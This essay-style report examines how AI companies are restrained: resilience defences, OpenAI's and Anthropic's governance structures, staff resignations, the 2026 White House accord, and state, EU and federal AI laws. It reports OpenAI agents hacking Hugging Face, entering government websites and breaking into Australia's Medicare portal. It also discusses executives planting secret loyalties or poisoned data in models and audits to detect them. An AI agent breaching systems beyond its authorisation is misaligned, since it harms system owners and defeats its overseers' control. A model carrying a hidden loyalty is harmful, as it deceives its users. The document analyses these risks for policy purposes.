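A different approach is to reduce the damage that any bad actor can do with AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a defence that depends on keeping models away from bad actors will eventually fail. Alignment alone isn't enough either, because anyone can retrain a well-aligned open-weight model. They therefore favour a broad range of defences and argue that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

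Resilience means that society can withstand an attack and recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued for building resilience as a complement to restricting what models can do. A bank that telephones customers before it moves a large sum can stop a fraudster with a cloned voice, whether the fraudster used an open-weight model or a stolen account. A hospital that can still treat patients without its AI supplier is safer from hackers and from a supplier or government that threatens to cut it off. Unlike most other measures in this debate, these protect against one kind of bad actor without giving more power to another.

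Kapoor and colleagues also think society has some time, because people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor gave evidence from fields where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals that tried an AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Such failures make careful organisations slow to adopt AI.

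Slow adoption is reassuring, but it is also a problem because defenders are often careful organisations too. A hospital has to test a new security system before relying on it, while a criminal can try an untested tool and lose little if it fails. However, Hadley notes that terrorist groups are not obviously quicker to adopt new technology than anyone else. Some defenders also adopt AI too quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it, which creates new weaknesses while defenders are still repairing old ones.

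Defenders may also have too little time to prepare. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, and by its measurements that lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Suppose a water company needs a year to replace a vulnerable control system after a closed model first proves able to break into it. The company would be exposed for two months if open-weight models caught up in ten months, but for eight if they caught up in four. By the time it had replaced the system, newer models may have found another vulnerability.

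This objection is more serious for some defences than for others. A bank can change its payment rules within weeks, and a software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. Replacing old equipment in hospitals and waterworks takes years, and preparing for an engineered disease may take even longer. Delaying the release of a dangerous model helps these slower defenders most, but only if they use the time to do this work.

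## What restrains the companies now, and does it work?

Boards, employees, public promises and laws restrain AI companies to some degree. Most of these restraints deal with accidents or with criminals who use a company's models, and few would hinder a chief executive who wanted to misuse those models. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, but he was back within days.

### Boards and trusts

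In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some of this power to a body whose job is to put the company's mission ahead of profit.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26 per cent of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025, so a public official has an interest in whether it keeps to them.

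Sam Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee would have to overrule that decision to stop a release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which gives him more distance from the business.

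Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries no right to profits but gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

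On paper, the trustees could replace most of the board, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

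Neither body is publicly known to have stopped a release. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) attributes the decision to the company itself.

OpenAI's board made its best-known attempt to restrain Altman on 17 November 2023, when it fired him for not being "consistently candid" with its members. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company could not have run without the staff and money it would have lost as a result.

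Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which makes it easier for outside investors to sue. They still cannot outvote the founders on general matters, because together they have only 49.9 per cent of the votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. Only shareholders can sue over that duty, and in a private company they need 2 per cent of the shares. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, at which a 2 per cent stake would be worth over $40 billion. In a listed company, shareholders can sue with shares worth $2 million.

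Such a suit would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest. Securities law may be a stronger restraint. A listed company that misleads investors about its risks can face lawsuits and an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so a false statement about safety could lead to a fraud case. But Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, such as Anthropic, from some of its rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

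OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

### Staff who object or leave

Employees who are hard to replace have more power than their contracts give them. In 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. This is the clearest case of an AI company's staff getting their way, and they used their power to protect the chief executive. Many also stood to make money from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt.

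In September 2026, by contrast, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

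A common reply is that when objectors resign, the company loses a check. Suppose 10 people in a team of 50 would expose a dishonest project if they worked on it, and an executive staffs one with five people picked at random from the team. The chance that at least one of the five would expose it is 69 per cent. If eight of the 10 objectors resign and the company replaces them with people who would keep quiet, the chance falls to 19 per cent. An executive who knew who the objectors were could avoid picking them, so both chances would be lower in practice.

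Staying at a company helps only if someone acts on the objection. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, citing the *New York Times*, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. Görgen adds that management told the employees tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Resigning at least deprives a company of scarce talent and warns the public that something may be wrong, though neither company is known to have cancelled a model because Coxon or Robinson left.

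A third option is to stay and report the problem to someone outside. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. It stopped after reporters exposed the practice. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also offer a channel for anonymous internal reports. They normally have to share these reports with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

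This protection was clearly written with powerful wrongdoers in mind, but it is narrow. An engineer who found that a model favoured a construction firm linked to the chief executive would probably not be reporting a catastrophic danger. California also protects employees who report suspected crimes, but that helps only if the model's hidden loyalty breaks a law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a two-page promise at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it too. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

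1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

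Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties or penalties. He spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. As Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves some questions open. Companies can adopt controls faster than Congress can pass a law, and according to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do."

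Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports, which go only to the companies' own boards. How much this matters depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so a committee that caught him misusing a model could not force him to stop. Anthropic's Trust would give a similar committee more protection.

The accord also barely specifies who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one because auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but there is no equivalent for AI auditors.

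Outside checks find things that companies miss. Görgen reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed Commerce Department and SEC websites without the company noticing. An auditor with good access might also find signs that an executive had tampered with a model. The accord's first two layers are less useful for this because the people who run them work for the executive.

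A company that breaks a public promise can face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. But when Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the FTC, the agency best placed to treat a broken promise as deception. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not publicly known to have stopped a release so far.

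### Laws, lawsuits and bills

Ordinary criminal law already covers a chief executive who uses AI to steal, hack or overthrow the government. The newer laws on frontier models matter mainly because they might expose or stop such conduct before it does harm.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement | Reach over a company's own leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Some, through rules on internal use, insiders and whistleblowers |
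| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general; up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Some, through required safety plans and incident reports |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Some, through risk assessment and security duties |
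| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Little, as it sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Same | Little over a model that stays inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Same | More, as government evaluators would work inside companies |

Of the American laws in force, SB 53 comes closest to addressing the problem. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models and explain how the company protects unreleased weights from tampering by insiders and outsiders.

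The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves a gap. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute in one of three ways. It could give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. If a chief executive personally directed a cyberattack, that would be human oversight, so the second category would arguably not apply. A plan to slant an election might not fit any of the three.

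Incident reporting rules have a similar gap. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Görgen. SB 53's deadline may not have covered this breach, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

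The European rules go further in letting the Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to guard against insiders, but Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company keeps for its own staff. It also exempts AI used purely for military or national security purposes, which is where a head of government would most want help. The US law that took frontier models off the market in June 2026 was an export-control regulation.

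Victims can sue without waiting for a regulator, but only if they know what happened. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such claims give companies a financial reason to prevent visible harm, but they are less of a deterrent to a secret loyalty, which victims may never discover. If a secret loyalty cheats rival bidders out of $100 million and they have a one-in-twenty chance of finding out, the company would pay only $5 million on average. Damages would have to be 20 times the loss to make up for the undiscovered cases, and courts rarely award that much.

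Competition law restrains owners by keeping alternatives available. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. The ruling helps rival chatbots reach users, but it would not stop Google from changing what Gemini tells its own users. Competition law can also discourage caution, because an agreement among rivals to slow down may look like a cartel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July 2026 to set up a joint standards body, whose members would have to show that its rules protect the public rather than simply keep out competitors.

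The three proposals in Congress would each let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do less to restrain a company's own leaders. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release, but an executive who wanted a private advantage would not release the model.

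The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with one Republican backer, would make such a secret harder to keep by placing government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models do *unintended* harm to third parties. But an executive who planted a loyalty would have intended what the model did, so a victim might have to rely on other laws. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

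Congress is unlikely to pass any of them soon. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive". All three would put the new regulator under the president, in the department that ordered the June withdrawal. That may work against a rogue company executive, but it would give a president who wanted to abuse AI another way to pressure developers.

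### Measures aimed at the people in charge

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write rules that stop their models from helping with a coup, whoever gives the order. Models that do AI research, for example, should refuse to bypass security controls or build secret loyalties into other models. Executives could then no longer rely on AI to do what human engineers would refuse to do.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic itself asks. But the document covers Claude's general-access models and not every specialised one, and a version trained only to be helpful would not refuse. An executive could also have the rule changed. Davidson and colleagues therefore say that a company's security must be able to stop even its own senior executives. This means no single person should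 be able to alter the training goals, run an unfiltered model or delete the records of having done so.

They argue that even powerful people have good reason to accept such limits in advance. If ten leaders are equally likely to be the one who seizes power, each has a 90 per cent chance of living under one of the others. The argument is weaker for a leader who expects to win, so companies would do better to adopt the limits while several of them are closely matched.

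Audits for secret loyalties would test whether anyone had broken the rules. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine the training data and the code as well as the model. Lamerton and Roger's experiments support this, since checking the data worked better than questioning the model. The accord's external auditor would need the same access and the right to choose what to examine, because executives who chose the sample could leave out any poisoned data.

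Another proposal is to share frontier models with several independent institutions, so that no small group has the best AI to itself. A legislature could then use a model as good as the president's to look for loopholes in an emergency decree, and a court could use one to check evidence produced by the government's AI. Governments would also buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. The institutions would need only accounts, not copies of the weights, which thieves could steal. But the company that provides an account can also close it, so the contract would have to prevent this.

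Cotra's rule that companies must sell any model they use internally would spread access further. It would have ended the head start that Anthropic and its partners had with Claude Mythos Preview, but it would also have given criminals the model before those partners could repair the software flaws it had found. A safer version would let a company use a new model internally only if several vetted outsiders, including competitors and public bodies, could buy access at the same time.

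The rule would also need to cover price and capacity. Otherwise, a company could formally comply by charging $1 million an hour, or by offering outsiders a hundred copies while it ran a million for itself. This problem will grow if the leading developers' share of the world's compute rises as fast as it does in Epoch AI's simple projection.

Cotra's other rule, that companies must train models to obey the law rather than the company, would limit what an executive could order a model to do. The rule would have to specify whose law applies, since a developer may sell to customers in a hundred countries, some of them dictatorships. It also might not stop a model from helping to plant a secret loyalty, which Davidson and colleagues point out may be legal. Their explicit ban on such help would fill that gap, so the two proposals work better together.

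Both of Cotra's rules need a third party to check that companies comply. An inspector could check the first by comparing hashes of the models running in a data centre with hashes of the models on sale. A hash is a short code computed from a model's weights, and it changes if any weight changes. A company could still hide a model on computers the inspector did not know about, so the inspector would also need to account for the company's chips. The second rule is much harder to check, because nobody can yet read a model's loyalties from its weights, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of them.

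Some critics of AI companies would instead give power to the people whose writing, pictures and conversations the models learn from. One person withholding their data makes no difference to a model, but a union of millions could demand payment or set conditions on how a developer uses the resulting model. The economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner proposed such unions in *Radical Markets* (2018).

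So far, the courts have come closest to restraining the companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a large sum for the authors but only about 1 per cent of what Anthropic has raised. The settlement gave the authors no say in what Claude does, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

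Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, because the studios needed new scripts. An AI developer already has copies of most of the text it wants and can generate more, so a data union would have to threaten to withhold something the developer still needs, such as fresh news or specialists' knowledge. Even a successful strike could only weaken the next model, and an executive could still misuse the current one.
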